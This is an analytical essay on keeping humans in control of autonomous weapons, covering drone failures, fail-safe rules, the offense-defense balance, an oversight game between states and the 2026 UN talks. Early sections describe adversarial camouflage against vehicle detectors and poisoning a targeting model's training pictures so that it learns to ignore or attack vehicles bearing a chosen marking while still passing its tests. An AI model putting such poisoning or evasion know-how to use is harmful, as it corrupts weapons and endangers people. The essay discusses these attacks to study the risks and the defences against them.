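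An attacker's main difficulty is predicting what the camera will see. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a pattern to a single picture, the model missed 47 per cent of the vehicle in places that the pattern did not cover. When the pattern had to work on every vehicle and from every height, the figure was only 6.5 per cent.

A pilot watching the video would immediately notice a garish sheet on a car roof. According to *VFACamou* (2026), people easily spot existing patterns of this kind. The paper describes a method meant to deceive human observers as well as drones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes another approach, which makes a vehicle look like the grass, trees or buildings around it. Human checks may therefore become less useful against camouflage, and they have never fully protected against decoys. A pilot may notice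 that a wooden tank has left no tracks in the mud, but a good decoy on a paved road can draw fire from both pilots and software.

Most of these tests measured whether an object could be hidden. A weapon that fails to detect a hidden tank has failed tactically, but it hasn't attacked anybody by mistake. Making a harmless object look like a target is more dangerous for stability, and these experiments provide little evidence of how easy that is.

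### False positions and corrupted software

A false satellite signal could lead a patrol drone five kilometres across a border while its computer still placed it on its own side. An operator whose map used the same signal would see the same wrong position, but might notice on the video that a river was on the wrong side of the drone. An officer who sees a false radar track can ask another radar crew whether they see it too, but their answer won't help if both screens show data from the same source. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack or fake the inputs of early-warning algorithms. Leaders who receive such a warning have only minutes to find independent evidence.

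Long before a battle, someone with access to a model's training pictures could alter a few of them so that the model learns to treat any vehicle with a certain marking as harmless, or as hostile. The model would still pass its tests as long as no test picture showed the marking. If 500 of a million training pictures were corrupt, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. A person reviewing the finished weapon's choices has a better chance of noticing the error, because a tank labelled "lorry" looks wrong to anyone who can see the picture.

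Poor training can cause the same failures as sabotage. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe how a model trained on vehicles in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that repeatedly adjusting a model for one test environment can worsen its performance elsewhere, and that such failures are hard to detect. A government whose weapon attacks the wrong vehicle may therefore not know whether sabotage or poor training was the cause.

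An enemy who alters a weapon's software could make it change targets, ignore a limit or wait for a particular date. A soldier beside a launcher might see it turn the wrong way, but an officer 50 kilometres away might see nothing unusual, because the same software could send normal readings to the officer's screen. Human oversight protects against compromised software only if the person has a source of information that the software doesn't control.

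Captured weapons make several of these attacks easier. Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, which is roughly the position of an army that has recovered a working drone and copied its model. The computer from the Russian drone found after the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted. An army with a copy of the model can test thousands of patterns in private and keep the one that works. The drone's owner may see only an unexplained rise in missed targets. Pilots might notice and report an odd new marking on enemy lorries, but unsupervised drones that send nothing back can't provide that warning.

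### When a thousand weapons share one flaw

Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. About ten will fail, and the chance of more than 20 failures is well under 1 per cent. If instead all 1,000 run the same software, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it disables them all, the average is still ten failures a day, but they all happen on about one day in 100, when every weapon fails at once.

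The army could limit the damage by buying four different programs and installing each on 250 weapons. If each program has its own 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the average remains the same:

| Arrangement | Average failures | Chance that at least 250 fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 10 | Practically none | Practically none |
| One shared program | 10 | 1% | 1% |
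| Four programs | 10 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |

Using a variety of programs makes a large failure more likely but a total one extremely unlikely. This holds only if the programs fail independently, and the Fraunhofer experiment suggests that vision models often don't. The researchers optimised their camouflage against one version of a popular detector called YOLO. On other versions, the score still fell by an average of 0.37, with drops ranging from 0.18 for the most robust model to 0.51 for the least. All of these models came from the same family and were trained on the same public collection of images, so an army might get more protection from models with less in common.

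A failure of this kind happened in a US Navy exercise in May 2025, with no enemy involved. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats, but more than a dozen that used Lattice, a program made by the American company Anduril, stopped because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. If each boat had had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the odds against a dozen failing at once would have been more than a quadrillion to one, so the boats must have had a problem in common.

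People seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a shared flaw causes 1,000 air-defence batteries to mistake a type of airliner for a missile, and each battery has an officer who catches 80 per cent of such errors. If the officers judge independently, about 200 batteries fire instead of 1,000. The errors would probably also be spread over hours or days as different aircraft passed, so news of the first error could warn the other crews.

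Officers don't always judge independently, however. They may have the same training, orders and fears, and a shared network may show them all the same false picture. A bad rule in a manual can mislead many crews at once, much as a bad line of code can affect many systems. In 1991, the Navy advised Aegis crews in general to treat silent contacts as enemies. But a crew can still notice that a contact is climbing away from the ship and disobey the manual.

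### Who ordered the attack?

A third party that wants two rivals to fight could try to deceive a weapon on one side into starting the fight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack, and fires back or recommends doing so. A smuggler or a militant group could exploit this by firing a rifle. A frightened human guard might also shoot back, but an officer can tell the guard to wait and can try to find out who is firing. The third party needs to deceive only one side, because the other side will then be replying to a real attack.

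The victim of an attack has to guess whether it was deliberate. Suppose that in a tense week there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival orders a small attack, and a 0.1 per cent chance that one of its weapons attacks without orders. If an attack comes, the victim should be about 95 per cent confident that the rival ordered it. If the rival's weapons are so easy to deceive or hack that the chance of an unordered attack is also 2 per cent, that confidence drops to 50 per cent. Because of this doubt, the victim may investigate before retaliating. But the rival can also use the doubt to excuse an attack it did order, and a victim that has heard the excuse before may retaliate after a genuine accident.

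The scale of an apparent attack is normally a useful clue to whether it is a mistake, as it was for Petrov in 1983. A government might dismiss one stray drone as a mistake but not 200 at once. This reasoning is less safe when the drones share software, because one corrupted update could launch all 200. Requiring a different officer to approve each launch would restore some of the clue's value, because 200 officers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

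The owner could try to prove its innocence by handing over the weapon's records and software. But the rival might learn from them how to deceive the rest of the fleet, so even an innocent owner has a reason to refuse. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which would give states a forum to share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. That might help a government explain an accident, but only if the rival believed the explanation.

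Doubt about where an attack came from can also draw in a country that had no part in it. In November 2026, Ukrainian drone boats attacked Russian ships in and near the Libyan port of Benghazi. *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight* (Altman, 2026) reports that a mothership supposedly launched them, but that Russia and officials from the Libyan National Army claim they set off from Albania. Albania, a NATO member, denies this. A remotely piloted boat would have raised the same question, so the case doesn't show that autonomy caused the confusion. But a boat without a crew has nobody aboard to question about where it came from, and if it also has no radio link, there is no signal to trace.

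A state that doubts its own weapons may become either more aggressive or more cautious. The government whose threshold for striking first was 0.4 expected damage of 40 if it struck first and 100 if the enemy did. If it discovers that the enemy may be able to switch off the government's weapons at the start of a war, waiting looks more dangerous. If the expected damage from an enemy first strike rises to 160, the threshold falls to 0.25. But if the government fears that its weapons are already faulty, its own first strike may fail. With a one-in-two chance of a failure that leads to damage of 110, the average damage from striking first is 75, and the threshold rises to 0.75 if the expected damage from an enemy first strike stays at 100.

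An enemy that boasts of having hacked a rival's weapons may provoke the attack it hoped to prevent. The danger is greatest if the rival believes that its weapons still work but may soon stop working.

### Attacking the human channel

Keeping a person in control gives an enemy another target. The enemy can block a stop command, forge one, or use a false report or an imitation of a commander's voice to deceive the person who sends it. A stop command meant as a safeguard becomes a shared vulnerability if one forged message can stop every drone in an army.

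The link that lets people control uncrewed systems can also fail without enemy interference. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of the satellite network Starlink left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. Tests in April had already shown that the network struggled when operators controlled several boats and drones at once.

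An accident in June 2025 shows how a human command can make a machine more dangerous. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a drone boat being towed out to sea with its autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock. The boat went into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, and sped off while still tied to the towboat. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone boat and was thrown into the water when the towboat capsized. Other crews had to come to the rescue.

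The makers then added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands. This is a sensible principle for weapons in general, because a forged order to attack, which can start a war, is more dangerous than a forged order to stop, which can lose a battle. Designers can let operators stop a weapon by radio but require someone to touch it before it can attack or before anyone can widen its limits. An enemy who breaks into the radio channel can then disarm the weapon but can't turn it on somebody else. The army has to accept the risk of being disarmed, and may be unwilling to if its survival depends on those weapons.

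Human channels of communication, if they are varied, are harder to corrupt completely than automated ones. A commander who receives a strange order can telephone a colleague, ask a question that an impostor could not answer, or refuse. These checks take too long when a weapon must react within seconds, but a nuclear launch order or a slow attack on a city allows more time for them.

### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

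A fail-safe weapon goes into its least dangerous state when something breaks. For a gun, that usually means not firing. Vehicles are harder to make fail-safe, because a stopped vehicle may be in somebody's way. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US naval test because of a software glitch, and another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* recounts that the idle Lattice boats also became a hazard to other vessels, and that sailors were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Stopping could also cause trouble near a disputed border, because a boat drifting at one knot travels almost two kilometres in an hour, which may be enough to carry it into another country's waters.

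Designers can choose between several rules, and the right choice depends on why the link failed:

| On losing contact, the weapon | If an enemy cut the link to help its own attack | If the link failed by accident in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or lands | The enemy has disarmed it and may capture it | It attacks nobody, but may drift or block traffic |
| Returns to base | The enemy has disarmed it for now | It attacks nobody if its navigation still works |
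| Continues to a target that a person chose | It can still attack | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Searches for new targets | It can still attack, even if the enemy has moved | It may start a fight that nobody ordered |
| Defends a small area within preset limits | It protects that area but not much else | It fires only at what comes close |

These choices matter more when many weapons lose contact together. A jammer near the front might affect 20 drones, but a satellite network failure could affect 1,000. If they all stop, anyone who can interrupt the network can disarm the army. If they all carry on, the army suddenly has 1,000 unsupervised weapons, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, without anyone having decided to end supervision.

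For defensive weapons, the last rule in the table avoids the worst of both outcomes. The border battery could keep firing within the limits its commander had set, so an enemy would gain less by cutting the link and a stray patrol jet would still be safe. An attack drone has no equally good compromise, because it operates in someone else's territory.

None of these rules helps if an enemy has altered the software that carries them out. The weapon therefore needs a separate device that can cut power to the trigger, with its own simple circuit that can't be updated by radio. The device could allow attacks for 30 minutes and then block them until a person renews permission with a code. An enemy who took over the main computer could then fire the weapon for at most half an hour. A drone can do a great deal of damage in that time, so the device should also limit how many shots the weapon can fire.

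## Does keeping human oversight preserve a defensive advantage or give it away?

A device that blocks a weapon until a person renews its permission protects a country's neighbours, but it may also leave that country's army without working weapons when an attack comes. Supporters of human oversight think a defender gains more than it risks by keeping people in control, while critics think doing so lets a less scrupulous enemy win.

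Critics and supporters of human oversight don't always mean the same thing by a defensive advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the "offense-defense balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage an attack does or the difficulty of carrying it out. One army may hold its ground better without oversight, but if every army on a continent did without it, starting a war there would be more tempting. Critics tend to worry about how well a single army can defend itself, while supporters tend to worry about the greater temptation to start a war.

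### What a defender gains by keeping people in control

A defence that fires at the wrong objects protects less. The Patriot errors of 2003 killed three people and deprived the coalition of much of its missile defence. Sauer reports that the software industry can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a weapon with five million lines would contain 500 to 2,500 errors, and each update could add more. Most would never matter, but a person who checks the weapon's choices at least doesn't share the software's errors.

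People can also save ammunition. Suppose 100 attack drones and 100 decoys approach a base that has 100 interceptors that never miss. If the software can't tell drones from decoys, about 50 drones get through. If people watching camera images pick out 60 of the decoys in time, only 140 possible targets remain for the interceptors, and about 29 drones get through.

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, similarly argue that bombing a worthless target wastes resources, strengthens the enemy's resolve and loses the attacker support at home and abroad. They cite a strike on an elementary school on the first day of the American war with Iran, which killed 175 people according to Iranian media. They blame an AI model for choosing the target, though not everyone accepts this. American procedure already let a person veto each target, so the case supports reviewing targets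 carefully more than it supports merely having a reviewer.

In computer networks, human approval can slow attackers down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) treats an intrusion as a race to get past each layer of defence before someone detects it. Defenders can win more of these races by requiring a person's approval for risky actions, because intruders have to wait for that approval too. Suppose an intruder has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of five layers. The chance of getting past all five is about 3 per cent. If the wait for approval halves the chance at each layer, the chance of getting past all five falls to about 0.1 per cent.

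A defender also benefits when its adversary keeps human oversight, because an attack that needs many people is hard to keep secret. If an attack takes 2,000 operators and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of warning the victim, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent. If software lets 20 people launch the same attack, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each state might do best to insist on human control of its adversaries' weapons. Even a state that distrusts its adversary's soldiers can still prefer them to machines, because soldiers can disobey orders.

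The claim that oversight reassures rivals is weaker. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes an old dispute among international relations theorists over whether a state can infer a rival's intentions from the way it arms itself. "Defensive realists" think it may be able to, while "offensive realists" think it can't, because an aggressor has good reasons to look peaceful. Even if the defensive realists are right, oversight is hard to signal, because the neighbour can't see whether the border battery waits for an officer's approval. It can find out whether the interceptors reach across the border, so a short range may reassure it more than any promise about who authorises firing.

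### How oversight could give the advantage away

The most familiar objection to human oversight is that a slow defender loses to a fast attacker. Scharre's *Hyperwar* describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, when combat moves too fast for people to keep up. A defender who still required human approval for every shot would then lose.

But the decision to fire is often a small part of the delay. In 2019 the US Air Force's chief of staff presented a simulated attack in which a satellite found an enemy ship and machines passed the data to aircraft and then to a destroyer. According to Sauer, only the destroyer's decision to fire a missile required a person. If such an attack takes ten minutes when people do everything, and the decision to fire takes 30 seconds of that, then having machines do the rest in five seconds cuts the total to 35 seconds. Removing the last person saves another 30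 seconds, which seldom matters when attacking a ship but may be vital when defending against a missile.

A second objection is that restraint may bring no benefit if a rival can't check it. Küsters and Conradie compare an unverifiable promise of oversight to what game theorists call "cheap talk". Reviews slow down a state that keeps the promise, while its rival has no reason to behave any differently. They reply that oversight prevents errors whatever the rival does, which makes up for much of this disadvantage. This is convincing for a bombing campaign, where a reviewer can take an hour over a target, but much less so for a ship with 16 seconds to respond.

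Numbers may be a stronger argument for autonomy than speed. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, among other things. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes one of the report's examples, in which 950 simple drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The mathematics comes from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, who worked out during the First World War that if every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. By this rule, 950 simple drones are a match for 475 that are each four times as good.

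Oversight affects this calculation because it requires people, who are scarce. An army with 300 pilots who each fly one drone can have 300 drones in the air. If each pilot supervised ten, it could have 3,000, and by Lanchester's rule its force would be 100 times as strong. Even if divided attention made each drone only a quarter as good, the force would be 25 times as strong. The rule favours the larger swarm whether it is attacking or defending, so this isn't evidence that autonomy helps defenders. But a state could be at a large disadvantage if it required a pilot for every drone and its enemy didn't. Pilots supervising ten drones would still be on the loop, however, and could call off an attack if they noticed a mistake.

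Autonomy might make restraint easier. Sauer, who wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, acknowledges the opposing argument that a machine has no instinct to protect itself and can always delay returning fire. A navy could station an uncrewed boat in front of a crewed ship and let the enemy shoot first. But someone has to program the machines to wait, and a commander who expects to lose a whole swarm to the opening attack has a strong reason not to do so.

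### Why autonomy may favour either side

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that the effect of autonomy depends on how armies use it, because they can add it to almost any weapon. A swarm of cheap drones can destroy air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but AI can also improve those defences. Software that sorts intelligence helps attackers find weak points and defenders plan ambushes. Uncrewed lorries could supply an advancing army, though they might not respond properly to an attack.

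Defensive weapons could be cheaper because they don't need to move and can be designed for ground the defender knows, so a state may be able to afford more of them. Kallenborn also expects unreliable machines to hurt attackers more, because defenders can more easily shape the battlefield in ways that confuse the machines. In Syria, Russia's uncrewed combat vehicle Uran-9 struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away, and its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving. Such a vehicle might still guard a bridge, but it would be poorly suited to capturing one. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the defender's advantage may shrink.

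Autonomy can make it easier to start a war because the attacker puts fewer of its own people at risk. Even defensive weapons can protect an invading army.

The low price of fixed weapons also helps the defender less than it seems to, because the attacker chooses where to strike. Suppose a mobile weapon costs three times as much as a fixed one and a border has ten sectors. The defender has to buy 1,000 fixed weapons to have 100 in every sector, which costs more than three times as much as the attacker's 100 mobile ones. The defender's cost advantage therefore depends on how many places it has to protect and whether it can afford to protect them all.

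### Why more drones may help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides' forces grow equally. In their model of a ground invasion, a front has ten points where an attacker could break through, and each point has room for a limited force, say 100 vehicles. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its vehicles evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can, and loses two vehicles for every defending vehicle it has to overcome. With equal forces, the model gives these results:

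| Vehicles on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 0 |

With 200 vehicles, the attacker fills two points, loses 40 vehicles at each and gets 120 through. With 500, it fills five points, but the 50 defenders at each point destroy all 100 vehicles sent there. As the attacking force grows, it can at first send more vehicles through thinly held points, but eventually no thinly held points remain.

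This result depends on counting the number of attackers that get through. The share that gets through falls throughout, from 80 per cent to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure makes sense if 120 vehicles can seize a city that 80 could not, but a defender who cared only about the share would welcome every increase.

The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will find, on average, 2.5 that the defender missed. If each side finds all ten, the defender can repair them all. In both models, a defender who fully covers a weak point can hold it, and with enough resources can cover every weak point.

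Missile defence probably doesn't work this way. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship, which fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. On average, 0.9 missiles get through. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, an average of nine get through, which could easily sink the ship. A solid wall of interceptors would stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think growing numbers favour the attacker at every scale.

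Drone swarms are somewhere in between. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn, so they might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that defenders will eventually benefit. They also assume that drones are the main defence against other drones, but guns or lasers may matter more.

Neither model includes human oversight, but a rule requiring one person per weapon may limit how many weapons a state can field. If the rule keeps the defender to 200 vehicles in the invasion model while the attacker has 500, 300 attacking vehicles get through, compared with none if both sides had 500. If it keeps both sides to 200, 120 get through, so even equal restraint can leave a defender worse off than equal growth. In missile defence, equal restraint helps the defender, because smaller numbers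 on both sides mean fewer hits. Setting limits in advance avoids much of the staffing problem, since one commander can set them for a thousand interceptors.

Even if large numbers eventually favour defenders, the transition could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large forces to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker.

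Forecasts of whether new weapons will favour attackers or defenders have a poor record. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to defenders. They expect the effects of adding more weapons to be easier to analyse than the effects of entirely new ones, because armies work out how to use new weapons partly by trial and error.

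### A game between two states

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how a state's best choice can depend on its rival's. Two states each decide whether to keep human oversight of their weapons. If both keep it, each gets 3. If only one drops it, that state gets 4 − *c* and the other gets 0. If both drop it, each gets 2 − *c*. The term *c* is the expected loss from the accidents, hijackings and unwanted escalation that a state brings on itself by dropping oversight.

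| *c* | Keep or drop, if the rival keeps oversight | Keep or drop, if the rival drops it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 2 | Drop it |
| 1.5 | 3 or 2.5 | 0 or 0.5 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 2.5 | 3 or 1.5 | 0 or −0.5 | Keep it |

When *c* is 0, both states drop oversight and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the game has this form whenever *c* is below 1. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI models, presents autonomous weapons as the same kind of game. In its scenario, a defence minister's worst outcome is to accept limits while the main rival quietly builds swarms.

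When *c* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to match the other. If *q* is the probability a state gives to its rival keeping oversight, it should keep its own if

*q* > 2 − *c*

At *c* = 1.5, a state has to think its rival is more likely than not to keep oversight. At 1.8, a 20 per cent chance is enough, and above 2 the state needs no trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a related model for a different race, to build AI far more capable than people. In that model, the harm from losing control can exceed the benefit of winning, in which case self-interest can lead a state to pause.

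Much of the dispute over oversight is about the size of *c*. If dropping oversight adds a 5 per cent chance of an unwanted clash, and the clash would mean a loss of 30, *c* is 1.5. At 2 per cent, *c* is 0.6 and both states drop oversight; at 10 per cent, *c* is 3 and both keep it. No flash war has happened, so nobody can say which figure is closest. Evidence that enemies can easily deceive or take over unsupervised weapons, or that automated exchanges tend to escalate, should raise the estimate. Better testing and tight limits on what the machines may attack should lower it.

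The value of *c* also depends on the supervisors' skill. If unsupervised weapons would cause expected damage of 3 and supervisors prevent 80 per cent of it, *c* is 2.4, and a state benefits from keeping them. If they prevent only 10 per cent, *c* is 0.3, and the state has little reason to resist pressure to remove them. If the machine makes fewer serious mistakes than its crew would, *c* is negative.

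The 0 for a state that keeps oversight when its rival does not is just as open to dispute. Suppose scattered bases, spare drones and good air defences let that state survive a faster attack and get 1 instead. With *c* at 1.5, it should keep oversight whatever its rival does, because 1 is better than 0.5. Oversight can make a defence more reliable, and a strong defence also makes it less risky to keep oversight.

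The game leaves out the harm that one state's accidents do to the other. Suppose *c* is 0.8, and each state that drops oversight also lowers its rival's payoff by 0.8. Both still drop it, because neither can prevent the other's accidents by changing its own policy. Each ends up with 0.4 instead of 3. Küsters and Conradie add that calculations of this kind leave out the civilians killed by targeting errors.

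Real states also decide repeatedly whether to keep human oversight, so one that drops it may provoke its rival to do the same later, if the rival notices. They can decide differently for different weapons. For example, a state can automate its missile defences and still require a pilot for its bombers.

### Which states are most tempted to automate

The two states in the game are equally strong, which is rare in practice. Suppose one of them has a small nuclear force and fears that a fast attack could destroy its ability to retaliate. If only that state keeps oversight, its payoff is −2 instead of 0. With *c* at 2.5, a secure state keeps oversight whatever its rival does. The insecure state keeps it only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

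Horowitz similarly claims that nuclear-armed states will take more risks with AI the less sure they are that they could retaliate. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that may feel vulnerable enough to want the speed and endurance of automation even if it is less reliable. More confident states may prefer to keep older, less automated procedures, especially for early warning and response.

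The effect could be large. An earlier calculation showed that automating retaliation reduces the total danger only if the machine launches by mistake less often than it prevents an attack. If automation would cut a secure state's yearly chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent, the state should accept no more than one mistaken launch in 10,000 years. For an insecure state whose chance would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the limit would be one in 200 years. The second government could therefore think it prudent to use a machine that launched by mistake once in 1,000 years, while the first would think it reckless, even though the machine would pose the same danger to both states' neighbours.

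Russia fits the claim less well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, but has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's perceived weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The United States, by contrast, chose a crewed bomber, the B-21, and in 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he liked "the man in the loop". The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, but it feared losing the leaders who would order their use, so the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how secure a government feels.

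Uncrewed nuclear forces might also make a vulnerable state more secure. Horowitz notes that a submarine or aircraft able to stay away from base for months would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack. A government could build such a vehicle and still require a person to order the launch, although nobody would be on board to question the order or notice a fault.

Autocratic governments have a further motive to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers. A few loyal officers could control a robotic force from a central post, leaving fewer people able to refuse an order or join a coup. Horowitz concedes that such governments may at first dislike delegating power to machines, but thinks their distrust of people could outweigh this reluctance. An autocrat would therefore like to remove the possibility of disobedience that makes human control attractive to neighbouring states.

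These predictions come from theory, and Horowitz expects the evidence to come only over the next few years. If the predictions are right, the states that most need persuading to keep human control will also be the least willing to promise it.

### Where each side is right

No single answer fits every weapon. The table compares approval of each attack with other arrangements, such as limits set in advance:

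| System | Individual approval gives the advantage away if | Individual approval preserves the advantage if |
|---|---|---|
| Last-second defence of a ship or vehicle | The attack leaves no time for a decision | Sensors farther away give the crew more warning |
| Air defence over a wide area | Many objects arrive that are clearly missiles | A slow or unclear track may be a crewed aircraft |
| Defence against drone swarms | Approvals run out before interceptors do | Interceptors are scarce and people can spot decoys |
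| Attack drones | The link usually fails before the pilot finds a target | A cable or relay keeps the pilot in contact |
| Software that recommends targets | Targets move on before anyone can review them | Reviewers have the time and authority to reject targets |
| Defence of computer networks | The system must wait for a person before blocking an intruder | The intruder must wait for a person before doing damage |
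| Nuclear retaliation | An attack could stop every person from ordering it | Enough weapons and commanders would survive |

The case against human oversight is strongest in last-second defence, where even most campaigners for human control accept automatic fire. There is also a good case against oversight in defence against drone swarms, but it supports removing only human approval of each shot, not limits set in advance.

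The case for human oversight is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm and a delay would do little. A reviewer who takes ten minutes to check a suspected command post rarely loses a battle by doing so. An officer who takes a minute to assess a slow aircraft near a tense border may lose a tactical opportunity but can prevent a war.

Attack drones are harder to judge because defenders need them too. An army trying to halt an invasion may have to hit supply lorries far behind the front, where jamming cuts off the pilot before the drone arrives. Keeping a person in control of every strike lets more lorries reach the invaders, but without that control the drones may hit the wrong vehicles, and opponents can use the same technology in the next attack. Full autonomy is easiest to justify in a small area that civilians have left and only the enemy's vehicles use. It is much harder to justify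 for a long-range swarm that waits near a rival's airfields in peacetime, because even if the swarm is meant for defence, it could disarm the rival within minutes, and the rival can't know what would set it off.

The critics' condition could conceivably hold for nuclear retaliation by a small or isolated state, but automation is a poor remedy. More mobile missiles, a second command post or a deputy with authority to give the order would also convince an enemy that retaliation would follow, without the risk of a faulty sensor triggering a launch.

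## Which rules keep humans in control when rivals fear falling behind?

A government can disperse its missiles or appoint a deputy commander on its own, but promising to keep people in control of its drones and air defences is harder because it has to guess what its rivals are doing with theirs. The Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called this a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The game between two states showed how it can lead both to drop oversight. Governments have tried to solve this problem through a UN treaty, national rules and public pledges. These measures make war less likely only if they change what weapons do in a crisis and governments still follow them when they suspect a rival of cheating.

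### Two more years of talks at the United Nations

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Jurist reports that at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether it is binding until the draft is finished.

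*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text on AI weapons became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the account is detailed. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. The convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 states could have done the same.

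Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward. The experts may write a good protocol by 2028, but Russia or the United States can still refuse to adopt it.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it said that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Løvold heard that the Russian delegates had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

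The United States preferred voluntary norms and asked for five more years of talks. A summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the *Guardian* the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise. The Associated Press account in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes both countries' resistance to wanting more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

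Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They argued that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, and Brazil added that armies are already using these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules.

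Bot Mutiny's summary lists China and Ukraine among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or said they were open to one. Both may give up little by agreeing to it. In 2018 China proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered only those that nobody can stop once they have started, so a ban using that definition would not cover a weapon with a working off switch. Ukraine officially fields no weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, and it would probably expect a treaty to restrict Russia more than itself.

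### Would a treaty have made war less likely?

Most supporters of a treaty want it to protect civilians, which only partly overlaps with keeping conflicts stable. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The border battery fires at aircraft, and a swarm waiting near a rival's airfields might attack only launchers and radars, so both could remain legal under that ban. The Red Cross also wants to limit where, for how long and on what scale armies use other autonomous weapons. Those limits would do more to contain a crisis, because they could confine an automated exchange to a small area and a few minutes. A rule that no automatic reply may use more force than the attack it answers would help even more, but it has little to do with protecting civilians, so humanitarian campaigners have less reason to ask for it.

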